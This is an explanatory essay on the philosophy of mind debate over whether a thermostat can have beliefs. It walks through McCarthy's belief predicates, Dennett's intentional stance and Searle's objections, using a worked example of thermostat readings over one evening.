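# Can a thermostat have beliefs? Mental and mechanical descriptions of simple control systems

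## One thermostat, two descriptions

A thermostat is a switch that turns a heater on and off to keep a room near a chosen temperature. Since the 1970s, philosophers have used it as a test case for what it takes to have a belief. A mechanistic description of the device gives its parts, their physical states and the laws that link them. For example, a strip of metal bends in the cold and closes a circuit. A mentalistic description attributes beliefs, goals and other mental states to the thermostat, such as believing the room is too cold and wanting it warmer. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that the mentalistic description is legitimate even for something this simple, although nobody needs it to understand how a thermostat works. The philosopher John Searle considered McCarthy's view one of the exaggerated claims that people make for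 computers. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, supplied much of the debate's vocabulary.

### How the switch works

An old-fashioned wall thermostat uses a bimetal strip, two thin layers of different metals, such as brass and steel, bonded together. Brass shrinks more than steel as it cools, and the layers can't slide past each other, so the strip curls with the brass on the inside. One end is fixed to the housing, and the free end moves slightly as the room's temperature changes. When the room gets cold enough, the free end touches an electrical contact on the brass side, current flows and the heater starts. When the room warms up, the strip straightens and leaves the contact, and the heater stops. Setting the temperature just means turning a dial that moves the contact nearer to the strip or farther from it. A higher setting moves it nearer, so the strip touches it after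 less cooling.

If a thermostat's switch closed and opened at exactly the same temperature, tiny changes in temperature would turn the heater on and off rapidly. Thermostats therefore have a dead band, a range around the set temperature in which they leave the heating as it is. In the version that the later argument relies on, from McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the heat goes on one degree below the setting, goes off one degree above it, and stays as it was in between. One way to build this is to put a small magnet beside the contact. The magnet pulls the free end of the strip across the last bit of the gap, so the contact snaps shut. It then holds the contact closed until the room has warmed well past the closing point and the strip pulls hard enough to break free.

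The heater affects the thermostat through the air in the room, not through a wire. It warms the air, the air warms the strip, and the strip switches off the heater. Engineers call this loop negative feedback because the heater's effect returns to counteract its cause.

Set the dial to 20°C, which puts the switching points at 19°C and 21°C, and suppose that an evening's readings come out like this:

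| Reading | Room temperature | Strip | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4°C, falling | clear of the contact | off |
| 2 | 19.5°C, falling | closer, still clear | off |
| 3 | 19.0°C, falling | snaps onto the contact | on |
| 4 | 18.8°C, lowest point | on the contact | on |
| 5 | 19.5°C, rising | on the contact, starting to pull away | on |
| 6 | 20.4°C, rising | on the contact, pulling harder | on |
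| 7 | 21.0°C, rising | springs off the contact | off |
| 8 | 20.4°C, falling | clear of the contact | off |

The room keeps cooling for a while after reading 3 because the radiators take some minutes to get hot. Readings 2 and 5 have the same temperature but opposite heater states, as do readings 1 and 6, so the temperature alone doesn't determine what the heater is doing. The heater's state also depends on which edge of the dead band the room temperature reached last. The contact stores this by being open or shut, which gives the device exactly one bit of memory. Given that bit, anyone who knows the strip, the magnet, the dial and the room temperature can say what the heater will do next.

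### The same evening in mental terms

McCarthy allows the thermostat three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He assigns the beliefs by a rule he calls a belief predicate. At readings 1 and 2, the thermostat believes the room is OK and does nothing. At reading 3 it believes the room is too cold, and since it wants the room to be OK, it sends the furnace a message. It still believes the room is too cold at reading 4. By reading 5 it believes the room is OK again and sends no message, so the furnace carries on as before. At reading 7 it believes the room is too hot and sends the furnace a second message, and by reading 8 it believes the room is OK again.

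At readings 5 and 6, the thermostat oddly believes that the temperature is OK while the heater is running. This is consistent with McCarthy's version, in which the thermostat has no belief about whether the heat is on or off. But nobody can tell what the thermostat believes from the contact alone, because the contact has two positions and there are three possible beliefs. On the most natural way of matching them, the difference between "too cold" at reading 4 and "OK" at reading 5 is how hard the strip is pulling, which doesn't affect the heater at those readings.

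Searle once asked McCarthy in person what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named the same three. Searle tells the story in his book *Minds, Brains, and Science*, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains in mental terms why a thermostat closed its switch at noon: it wanted a room at 65 degrees, noticed that this one was colder, and had a thought about what closing the switch would achieve. Unlike McCarthy's description, Bennett's gives the thermostat a view about its own switch. So even a device with one moving part can be described in mental terms in more than one way.

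Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about the weather has it, and so does the hope for a letter, even if nobody has written one. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, capitalized the word to distinguish it from doing something on purpose. A mechanistic description can include the curvature and temperature of the strip listed in the table without treating either as being about anything, but the belief that the room is too cold is about the room.

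Ascription is the act of saying that a system has a certain mental state. McCarthy asks how to ascribe mental qualities to physical systems, whereas philosophers had long asked how mental qualities might reduce to physical ones. He ascribes these qualities one at a time, so a thermostat can have three beliefs without having other mental qualities or a mind. He declines to answer people who say that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does some other particular thing.

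### Dennett's three stances

Dennett started from the problem of predicting what a thing will do next. He described three ways to do this, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, one predicts an object's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the thermostat, that means looking at the two metals, the gap and the magnet. This always works in principle, though it may be hopeless in practice for a complicated object. It is also the only stance that works in freak conditions. Dennett (1981) remarks in *True Believers* that anyone trying to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do should go back to physics, and the same holds for a thermostat with dirt on its contact.

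Someone taking the design stance ignores what an object is made of and assumes it will work as its designer intended. Dennett's standard case is the alarm clock. People who see the alarm hand pointing to seven expect a noise at seven, whether the clock contains springs or silicon chips. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, gives the example of a motel alarm clock that does its job for a traveller who has never seen it before. Similarly, someone who sees a thermostat set to 20 expects the heating to come on a bit below 20 and go off a bit above it. These predictions fail when the device breaks.

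To take the intentional stance is to treat the object as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it is for, then what it ought to want, and then expects it to do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs. The thermostat hangs on the living-room wall, so it ought to know how warm the living room is. It is there to keep the room at about 20°C. When the room gets too cold, therefore, it will call for heat. Dennett himself uses the example, and says that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. (McCarthy's would wait one degree longer.)

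This last stance is the riskiest, since anyone who takes it assumes that the object is both in working order and well designed. It is useful for objects like the chess computer, Dennett's example in 1971. The best chess programs of that time were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, and an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect it. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradiction.

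The mechanistic description of a thermostat belongs to the physical stance and the mentalistic one to the intentional stance. The design stance lies between them because it brings in purposes but no beliefs. For a thermostat, it is a serious competitor. McCarthy's own switching rule, on at 19°C and off at 21°C, is a design-stance description, and it predicts the heater column of the table just as well as the three beliefs do. Dennett's chess player had no such simple rule to use.

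### From the torpedo to the thermostat

The idea that a machine might have a goal entered this debate well before the idea that it might have beliefs. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) introduced it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Andrew Pickering of the University of Exeter traces the essay to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, a field of work on complex systems that flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

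Rosenblueth and colleagues examine an object's inputs and outputs and leave its internal structure aside. They call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think the notion too useful to give up. Some machines don't fit the definition. A roulette wheel is designed precisely to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move toward any final state. They call machines such as a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful".

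The torpedo uses negative feedback in a strict sense, meaning that the margin of error between its position and its goal controls what it does next. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow call behaviour of this kind "teleological", an old word that philosophers had used for explanation by ends. They drop the idea that a future event causes a present one, so a fully deterministic machine can qualify. They also find the same disorder in machines and people. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its goal by more and more, and a patient with damage to the cerebellum, asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, swings the glass more widely as it gets closer.

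Rosenblueth and colleagues do not include a thermostat among their examples, but a heating system fits their definition well enough, because at reading 3 the error is one degree, and that error starts the heater. However, they count an object as purposeful only if it supplies the energy for its own output, and a thermostat switches energy that comes from elsewhere. Strictly speaking, the purposeful object is probably the thermostat and furnace together.

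The 1943 account describes goals and error signals but not beliefs. Dennett added beliefs in 1971 because a system's goal can't be used to predict its behavior without also specifying what information it has. McCarthy's draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, dated 29 April 1976, already contains the thermostat's switching rule and the three beliefs, but not the goal. The goal appears in the 1979 text, which Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory issued as a memo in March of that year and which was to appear in a book of essays on philosophy and AI. McCarthy admitted that he chose the thermostat partly to provoke people who thought it was always sloppy to describe machines in mental terms.

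Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, and dismissed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He had never meant that all machinery, including telephones and light switches, has beliefs. He compared the thermostat's place among believers to that of 0 and 1 among the numbers.

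In 1983 McCarthy took the case to a wider public with *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, which he drafted for *Psychology Today*. His August draft quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have dropped the quotation marks. He was more guarded in *Themes from John Searle* (1987), where he wrote only of "weak" mental qualities, which are properties of a machine's internal state that correlate with its behaviour in some of the ways that a person's genuine mental qualities do. He made the change because the objections, especially Searle's, were so vigorous, and he ended the note by admitting that the distinction between weak and genuine wasn't clear to him.

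### True, useful, or excluded?

People who argue about the thermostat are often answering different questions. One is whether the mental description is true. McCarthy calls an ascription of mental qualities to a machine "legitimate" when it expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. In 1971 Dennett thought it was a mistake to ask whether the chess computer really had beliefs, since he had not defined intentional systems as really having them. But ten years later he wrote that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. The "voluminously" condition would be hard for a device with only one goal and three beliefs to meet.

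Whether the description is useful is a separate question, and the answer depends on who is using it. McCarthy counts an ascription as useful when it helps someone understand a machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. The description may help the owner of the blanket, but it tells a heating engineer with the strip in her hand almost nothing. Usefulness is also neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Sailors can navigate well by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though no such sphere exists. McCarthy conceded that nobody studying thermostats needs to ascribe beliefs to them, but maintained that the ascription was legitimate.

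A further question is whether the mechanistic description excludes the mentalistic one. McCarthy reports the view that one should avoid mental terms for any system whose behaviour can be described without them, which is the redundancy objection. Someone could grant that talk of a thermostat's beliefs helps children and still hold that anyone who knows about the metal strip has no reason to talk that way. Someone else could deny that the thermostat has beliefs on different grounds, for instance that nothing in a metal strip is about anything, while accepting that a complete physical account of the brain would not undermine the claim that humans have beliefs. Searle is closer to this second position, since he takes human intentionality to be a product of the brain's causal features.

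## How McCarthy assigns beliefs to a thermostat

McCarthy sets two tests for an ascription, legitimacy and usefulness, and an ascription can meet one without meeting the other. He thinks ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure but most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely. Because a thermostat's structure is known, it is a good example of what an ascription involves but a poor example of its benefits.

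An ascription gives information only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from its other possible states, or from the state of another machine. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" gives a little information, since it is true at readings 3 and 4 of the 20°C evening and false at the other six.

To be legitimate, an ascription must also give "the same information" about a machine as about a person, a requirement that is harder to interpret. If a man hears that his flatmate thinks the room is too cold, he learns that she has noticed the temperature and will probably turn up the heating. He also learns that she could say so, or change her mind after looking at a thermometer. Only the first two points apply to the thermostat. McCarthy does not require the other two, so he needs another way to tell a good ascription from a bad one.

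### A rule from states to sentences

B(s,p) means that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. A belief predicate is a rule that gives a yes or no for every pair of state and sentence.

McCarthy says only that the thermostat's beliefs go with its states "in the obvious way". With his one-degree margins, the obvious way is presumably this, where t is the temperature that the strip registers and d is the setting on the dial:

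- B(s, "The room is too cold") is true when t ≤ d − 1.
- B(s, "The room is too hot") is true when t ≥ d + 1.
- B(s, "The room is OK") is true when t lies between those values.

B is false for every other sentence. The observer picks the language of the sentences for convenience. It could be French, and nothing in the machine has to resemble a sentence.

This is a structural definition, because it defines belief by the state of the machine. A behavioural definition would use what the machine does or tends to do. McCarthy found behavioural definitions awkward because one mental state can keep another from showing. For example, someone may think a person is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. A cruder version of this problem arises if somebody cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. The strip still bends at 19°C, but the furnace doesn't respond. McCarthy would still like to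 say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since that may well help whoever repairs it.

### Why there is no general formula

The rule just given covers one kind of device. A general definition would be a single formula B(W,M,s,p) that is true whenever machine M, in world W and state s, believes p. McCarthy did not see how to write one and thought it impossible, though he gave no proof. Part of the difficulty shows up even among thermostats. Whether a bimetal thermostat believes that the room is too cold depends on how far a strip has curled. In another model it might depend on the tilt of a drop of mercury or a number in a chip's memory, and these have no obvious physical property in common. McCarthy similarly says of computing in general that anything that can be built out of relays can be built out of neurons, so physics doesn't determine which information processes exist.

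McCarthy gives a different reason in *Ascriptionism* (1983), a set of drafts. A child who says "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand" hasn't learned a rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if". Adults who try to state such a rule are puzzled at first and then give answers that are plainly wrong. Whether people ascribe a belief can depend on how the question came up, in ways they later agree were irrelevant. If so, philosophers can't extract an exact definition of belief from ordinary usage.

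McCarthy therefore uses a second-order predicate, β(W,M,B), which means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. B is a first-order predicate, true or false of states and sentences, while β is true or false of predicates such as B. Because β applies to a whole proposed rule for assigning beliefs, it needs no list of beliefs and no mention of metal strips. B is "good" if the beliefs it assigns agree with our ideas of what M would believe, even if those beliefs are false.

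McCarthy thought the distinction between first-order and second-order definitions might clear up some old disputes. The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that nobody could define an artificial man's mental qualities in physical terms, even with full knowledge of how it was built. McCarthy thought this argument worked against first-order definitions but not second-order ones. He also conjectured that many informal arguments against reducing the mind to physics would turn out to be sketches of arguments that mental concepts need second-order definitions. He hoped for a theorem in mathematical logic that would separate the two kinds of definition, but didn't have one.

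### The criteria

What makes a B good? McCarthy lists seven criteria, which he admits are somewhat vague:

1. The machine's beliefs in any state include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of them.
2. The beliefs change reasonably over time. New ones follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or arrive as messages or observations, and the set doesn't change too rapidly.
3. The beliefs are as consistent as possible. He expects that we will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs, to people as well as machines.
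4. The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, which are beliefs of the form "It would be good if...". Changes in its internal state also count as changes of belief, as far as that is reasonable.
5. If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless one of its goals involves lying.
6. Some machines have beliefs about their own minds, such as a belief that they don't know how to fly to Boston.
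7. Fewer beliefs are better than more, and stable ones are better than changeable ones, provided that they still account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

The last criterion is economy. If B2 assigns every belief that B1 does and some others, but B1 accounts for everything B2 accounts for, McCarthy prefers B1. The 1976 draft has the general preference for economy but not this rule. McCarthy also prefers a predicate that fits a family of machines to one that fits a single machine.

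McCarthy briefly checks the thermostat against the list. Its beliefs come from observation, and its messages to the furnace serve its one goal. It does no reasoning, and it issues commands rather than assertions. He calls its beliefs consistent because they are independent, but they aren't quite independent, since a room can't be too cold and too hot at once. They are consistent because the rule never assigns two of them at the same time.

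McCarthy doesn't discuss the obvious consequences of the thermostat's beliefs. "The room is too cold" plainly implies "The room is not too hot", but his thermostat doesn't have the second belief. He would probably leave it out, because adding it would make the belief predicate less economical without helping to predict anything new. His criteria can therefore conflict, and he doesn't say how to weigh them.

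McCarthy says that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has only modest intellectual benefit. It is more useful for describing the whole class of possible thermostats, because the three beliefs stay the same even when models measure and represent temperature differently.

### The rule at work

The table applies the three-belief rule to the same evening, with the dial at 20°C. The last column uses a slightly more complex predicate that McCarthy also mentions, under which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be.

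| Reading | Room temperature | Heater | Three-belief rule | Richer rule (target always 20°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4°C, falling | off | OK | it is 20.4°C |
| 2 | 19.5°C, falling | off | OK | it is 19.5°C |
| 3 | 19.0°C, falling | on | too cold | it is 19.0°C |
| 4 | 18.8°C, lowest point | on | too cold | it is 18.8°C |
| 5 | 19.5°C, rising | on | OK | it is 19.5°C |
| 6 | 20.4°C, rising | on | OK | it is 20.4°C |
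| 7 | 21.0°C, rising | off | too hot | it is 21.0°C |
| 8 | 20.4°C, falling | off | OK | it is 20.4°C |

The belief "OK" covers five readings. The heater is off in three of them and on in the other two, so an observer has to infer the thermostat's beliefs from the sensed temperature, not from the switch.

This leaves no belief corresponding to the contact's one bit of memory. McCarthy wants internal changes to count as changes of belief where that is reasonable, but under his rule a change in this bit doesn't count as one. He avoids the problem by having his thermostat send messages, so the furnace stores the bit instead.

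McCarthy thinks it isn't clear which of the two predicates is better, but he would use beliefs about the actual temperature if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer. Suppose a family is shivering at 17°C and the heating stays off. If the predicate allows only three beliefs, they can say only that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is OK. The richer predicate allows two diagnoses. The thermostat may believe that the room is at 20°C, in which case it needs recalibrating, or it may correctly believe that the room is at 17°C but also believe that it should be that cold, in which case somebody should turn the dial. The bimetal thermostat has separate parts for its beliefs about the actual and desired temperatures, since the strip's curl depends on the room's temperature and the contact's position depends on the dial.

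The simpler rule also gives an odd result when someone moves the dial. If the setting goes from 20°C to 23°C at reading 1, the thermostat's belief changes from "OK" to "too cold", although it has received no new information about the room. Under the richer rule, only the belief about the target changes.

The richer rule is less economical, though. The temperature belief it assigns changes seven times over the eight readings, compared with four times for the belief assigned by the simple rule. The richer rule also needs a tolerance. At reading 2, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19.5°C and should be at 20°C, but it does nothing. To explain this, either the goal has to be a range of temperatures or the thermostat has to believe that half a degree doesn't matter.

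### What McCarthy leaves out

McCarthy's thermostat has no opinion about the heater, the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. It also has no beliefs about itself, so when it believes that the room is too hot, it doesn't believe that it believes this.

McCarthy also doesn't think the thermostat has to understand the concept of "too cold". The sentence "The room is too cold" has an internal structure that comes from our language. A person who believes the room is too cold can reuse part of that thought to wonder whether the soup is too cold. The thermostat can't recombine the parts, because it has only a single condition to which an observer attaches the whole sentence.

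The economy rule is there partly to ensure that stones get no beliefs. Without it, someone could say that a stone wants to stay where it is, believes that lying still is the way to do so, and acts accordingly. A predicate that assigns no beliefs accounts for the stone equally well, since there are no changes to account for, so the rule selects that predicate. This depends on what "accounts for" means. If an explanation in terms of metal and magnets counted, the rule would also select the predicate with no beliefs for the thermostat, instead of the one with three.

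Complexity doesn't determine whether a system can be assigned beliefs. McCarthy observes that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. He thinks the same may be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. One odd result is that something with beliefs can be part of something without them, since a car's cooling system normally contains a thermostat.

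### Beliefs within an approximate theory

In the 1979 text, McCarthy describes a second new kind of definition, which he calls definition relative to an approximate theory. In his view, some concepts have a meaning only inside a simplified theory, and nobody can make them more precise than that theory allows.

McCarthy starts with a detailed theory T and a rougher theory T'. Each describes the world by a state, s in T and s' in T'. A condition determines when T' applies, and a relation determines which rough state corresponds to which detailed one. For the thermostat, T could cover the strip, the magnet and the air, while T' covers only beliefs and a goal. The strip being at 18.8°C in T then corresponds to "believes that the room is too cold" in T'. T' might not apply if there were a lump of dirt on the contact.

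T' may also contain things that match nothing in T, and McCarthy's examples are counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that in a theory u = f(x,y,z), with f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5, and that x, y and z are all currently 1, so u is 3. Within the theory, "If x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because it means changing x and leaving y and z alone.

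Someone could object from outside the theory that, in the real world, y would become 3 if x were 2. McCarthy doesn't say what f is, but 2x + y fits both of his values and would make u equal to 7 in this case. The law is still the same, but the objector has changed two quantities instead of one. McCarthy says that the theory has a Cartesian product structure, meaning that one can change its quantities separately, like coordinates. The world itself usually isn't already divided up that way.

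*Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986) gives an example from geometry. If the x-coordinate of the point (1,2,3) were 7, its distance from the origin would clearly be the square root of 62. But it is unclear how far the point would be from the origin if it were 5 away from (2,2,2), because many points are that distance from (2,2,2). McCarthy is content to leave counterfactuals of this kind without a truth value.

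McCarthy's everyday example of a counterfactual is a beginner who falls while skiing. One instructor says he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and another says he would have if he had put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree on who was right. They use a shared theory, in which a skier is a set of masses with joints, to work out what a different movement would have done, without imagining a whole alternative world. If the film shows that the skier hit a tree root, his knees are irrelevant. In *Ascribing mental qualities* (1987), notes for a philosophy colloquium in Texas, McCarthy insists on keeping the theory as an explicit part of the counterfactual. Replacing it with "the best theory that fits the facts" would make the answer depend on much of what the instructors had ever experienced or read.

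At reading 3, the thermostat closed the circuit. In the theory of beliefs and goals, it would not have done so if it had believed that the room was OK, because we change the belief and keep the goal the same. To work out the answer from the physical mechanism, we first have to specify whether the room was warmer, the dial was lower or the strip was stuck, and what else would have been different as a result. McCarthy wanted to define deliberate action using counterfactuals like this one, as an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different.

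McCarthy distinguishes questions within an approximate theory from the question of whether the theory as a whole is justified. People can settle questions within the theory even if they disagree about philosophy. Whether the thermostat believes the room is too cold at 18.8°C is one of these questions, and the answer is yes. His critics doubt that a theory of beliefs suits thermostats at all, and the function example doesn't help resolve that doubt.

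### Could different beliefs fit as well?

β can pass more than one B. McCarthy says so himself, and he adds that it would be bad if widely different sets of beliefs met his criteria for the same machine. He isn't worried by vagueness as such. As McCarthy, in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, later pointed out, it is definite that people climbed Mount Everest in 1953 even though nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to the mountain. But a thermostat is more like one of the disputed rocks than like the summit. The 1983 drafts recommend studying belief at the centre of its range, in cases where almost everyone agrees, and the thermostat isn't one of those.

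McCarthy answers the worry about rivals mainly by comparing the problem to codebreaking. Someone solving a cryptogram guesses at the cipher and at parts of the message until a plausible text comes out. The solver never proves that the solution is unique, but a second one almost never turns up unless the cryptogram is very short. β corresponds to the general idea of a cipher and B to the particular cipher used. In *Approaching Epistemology from Artificial Intelligence* (1979), McCarthy says he knows of no substantial cryptogram with two solutions. The rare discrepancies involve single letters that usually appear only once.

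McCarthy (1986) took up the point again in a letter to Dennett, who had cited artifacts with more than one possible interpretation. He called such examples misleading, because they are rare and depend on some symmetry in the problem. He cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had shown that a second solution to a coded message is improbable when the key is much shorter than the information in the message. He also sent Dennett two exceptions as puzzles. One is a short message of 30 letters, "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). The letter m occurs only once in it, so the coded text could equally well be decoded as saying that the prisoner is *fort*, or strong.

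A thermostat's behavior is a much shorter message. In each of the three temperature zones, the device can start the heater, stop it or leave it alone, which makes 27 possible patterns of response. Identifying the pattern takes less than 5 bits of information. The key is a reading of the thermostat, which combines one of six ways to match three beliefs to three zones, one of three possible goals, and one of two views about whether the furnace warms or cools the room. That makes 36 combinations, or slightly more than 5 bits. The count is rough, and someone else might set it up differently, but the key is clearly not much shorter than the message.

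Other sets of beliefs that fit the thermostat's behavior are also easy to find. Suppose the thermostat believes that the room is too hot at 19°C and too cold at 21°C, and that the furnace cools the room. It still does what it believes will make the room OK, and the same number of beliefs change at the same moments. This is the kind of symmetry McCarthy had in mind. He could exclude it by requiring the beliefs to be observations of the room, or by appealing to the world W, in which furnaces give off heat.

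Another rival rule, which is harder to dismiss, has the thermostat believe "The room needs heat" whenever the contact is closed and "The room doesn't need heat" whenever it is open. This rule uses two sentences instead of three, and the belief changes twice in the evening instead of four times, so it seems more economical than McCarthy's own predicate. It also predicts the heater perfectly and captures the memory that the three-belief rule leaves out. The three-belief rule has the advantage of distinguishing readings 4 and 5, but the heater is on at both.

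The choice matters because, on McCarthy's definition, a machine believes p in state s if all the "reasonably good" predicates assign it that belief. At reading 3, one predicate assigns "The room is too cold" and the other assigns "The room needs heat". If both predicates are reasonably good and we count only the sentences they assign, they have none in common, so the thermostat believes nothing. Although a defender could say that these two sentences mean much the same thing at reading 3, at reading 6 the room is OK according to one predicate and needs heat according to the other.

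McCarthy limited his claim of uniqueness to "systems of practical interest" and, in the letter, to "reasonably elaborate" robots. He argued that if rival sets of beliefs were common, we would notice ambiguities in what we ascribe to our acquaintances and be unable to resolve them. This is decent evidence that people agree on which beliefs to ascribe, but weaker evidence that only one set fits, because people who share a theory of belief would agree anyway. Davidson and his fellow philosopher W. V. Quine held that there can never be one uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

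The comparison with ciphers has another weakness. A cryptogram's solution can be checked against the original text, but a thermostat has no such text. McCarthy also considers a program that does have one, because it stores its beliefs as explicit sentences. He says he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if his criteria approved an entirely different set of beliefs for this program as readily as the sentences its designers put in.

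Later researchers turned some of his criteria into mathematics. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a counterpart of B that maps a machine's internal states to probabilities about a hidden world. When the machine receives an input, its new state must map to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, and its actions must be the best ones for its goal given those beliefs. This makes "reasonable change" and "action that serves the goals" exact. If the heater's state counts as the thermostat's action, the three-belief rule can meet this standard only if on and off are equally good when the room is OK, because the same "OK" belief goes with both. Biehl and Virgo require only that beliefs be consistent, not correct, so they can check the machine without looking at its surroundings, whereas McCarthy's β includes the world.

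In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal in the best possible way, given some beliefs, though the beliefs may be trivial. If a system's behaviour is deterministic, there is always a set of beliefs and goals for which that behaviour is the only best choice. For example, the system could believe that any other behaviour would immediately make success impossible. A thermostat would then believe that it can succeed only if it switches on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and a stone would believe that it can succeed only if it lies still. Many other, very different sets of beliefs may also fit the same behaviour.

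This doesn't refute McCarthy, who claimed only that rival *good* predicates are rare. But it does mean that we have to choose between predicates mostly by their economy and their agreement with our intuitions, and he left both criteria vague. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the trivial beliefs would ever usefully explain a real agent, but their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which beliefs are better. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limits such as a small memory, but they have only begun to work on it.

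## Does knowing the mechanism rule out the mental description?

Even if one belief predicate for the thermostat is better than all its rivals, the redundancy objection still applies, because it applies to all of them. An engineer who knows the room temperature and the position of the contact can predict what the heater will do at every reading of the 20°C evening. Attributing beliefs to the thermostat doesn't improve these predictions but makes them worse, which is normally a reason to drop a hypothesis. The belief "OK" goes with both a running heater and a silent one, and anyone who relies on the beliefs will be misled when there is dirt on the contact.

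One of Dennett's arguments also supports the objection. The lectern in his lecture room, like McCarthy's stone, could be described as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett doesn't count it as a believer because this description doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. We already knew it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs to fit. An engineer who has taken the cover off a thermostat is in much the same position, because she knew that the contact would close at 19°C before anyone mentioned beliefs.

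In 1980, Searle reasoned in a similar way about a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer in its skull simulating every synapse of a human brain. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he says that we would stop crediting it with intentionality if we had another way to explain what it does, especially if we found out that it ran a formal program. He then imagines a man inside the robot who receives symbols from its sensors and follows rules to send other symbols to its motors, without knowing what any of the symbols are for. Once we learned this, Searle says, we would regard the robot as an ingenious mechanical dummy and would have no reason left to think it had a mind.

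Knowing the mechanism could count against the mental description in at least three ways. Suppose a family says the thermostat thinks it's too cold, and then a heating engineer takes off the cover and explains the strip and the magnet. If the two descriptions contradict each other, the family was wrong all along. If the mental description is true but unnecessary, the family is still right, but the engineer can explain everything without it. If the mental description is justified only while the mechanism is unknown, the family was entitled to it until the engineer explained how the thermostat works. Searle's remark sounds most like the third claim, because he thinks the robot's mind is a reasonable hypothesis until we find out how the robot works.

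### Do the two descriptions contradict each other?

Norman Malcolm's *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968) argues that a mechanical explanation of behavior does rule out a mental one, although it is about people. We ordinarily explain what people do by their purposes, such as wanting to catch a bus. A complete neurophysiology would instead explain their behavior with a systematic theory that doesn't mention purposes and rests on contingent laws, which could have been otherwise. Explanations by purpose don't belong to a theory, and Malcolm thinks the connection they rely on, between wanting something and acting to get it, isn't contingent. If a woman wants to catch the bus and thinks she has to run for it, she will run unless something prevents her. Malcolm thinks this is part of what "want" means.

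*Malcolm's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that many students of behaviour thought purposive explanations would often be true but would depend on more fundamental neural laws, and that people might eventually stop using them. Malcolm disagreed, arguing that if a desire and the action it explains are connected by meaning, a neural law can't be what connects them. He also argued that if the state of a man's nerves is enough to make him climb a ladder, he would have climbed it whatever he wanted, so he didn't climb it because he wanted to inspect the roof.

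The weak point is "whatever he wanted", which assumes that the man's wants could have been different while his nerves stayed exactly the same. We can check the corresponding assumption for a thermostat, because McCarthy's rule ties its belief to the state of its strip. With the dial at 20°C, a thermostat whose strip is at the 19°C position must believe that the room is too cold. So it is wrong to say that the strip would have closed the circuit whatever the thermostat believed. The mechanistic description also doesn't contradict the mental one. A complete inventory of the strip, the magnet and the dial doesn't include the claim that the thermostat has no beliefs, so that claim needs a separate argument.

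McCarthy points out that a computer can be described at several levels. A transistor's chemistry and electric fields give it its properties as a circuit element. Transistors make up logic gates, the gates make up a machine that obeys a certain code, and programmers write in languages that other programs translate into that code. A list of the machine's voltages and the statement that it is sorting names can both be true. McCarthy does see a difference between computers and minds, which is that programmers can ignore the gates because the higher level is enough to determine a program's outcome, but nobody can fully predict people from their beliefs and goals. The three-belief description of a thermostat is also slightly incomplete, because it leaves out the contact's one bit of memory.

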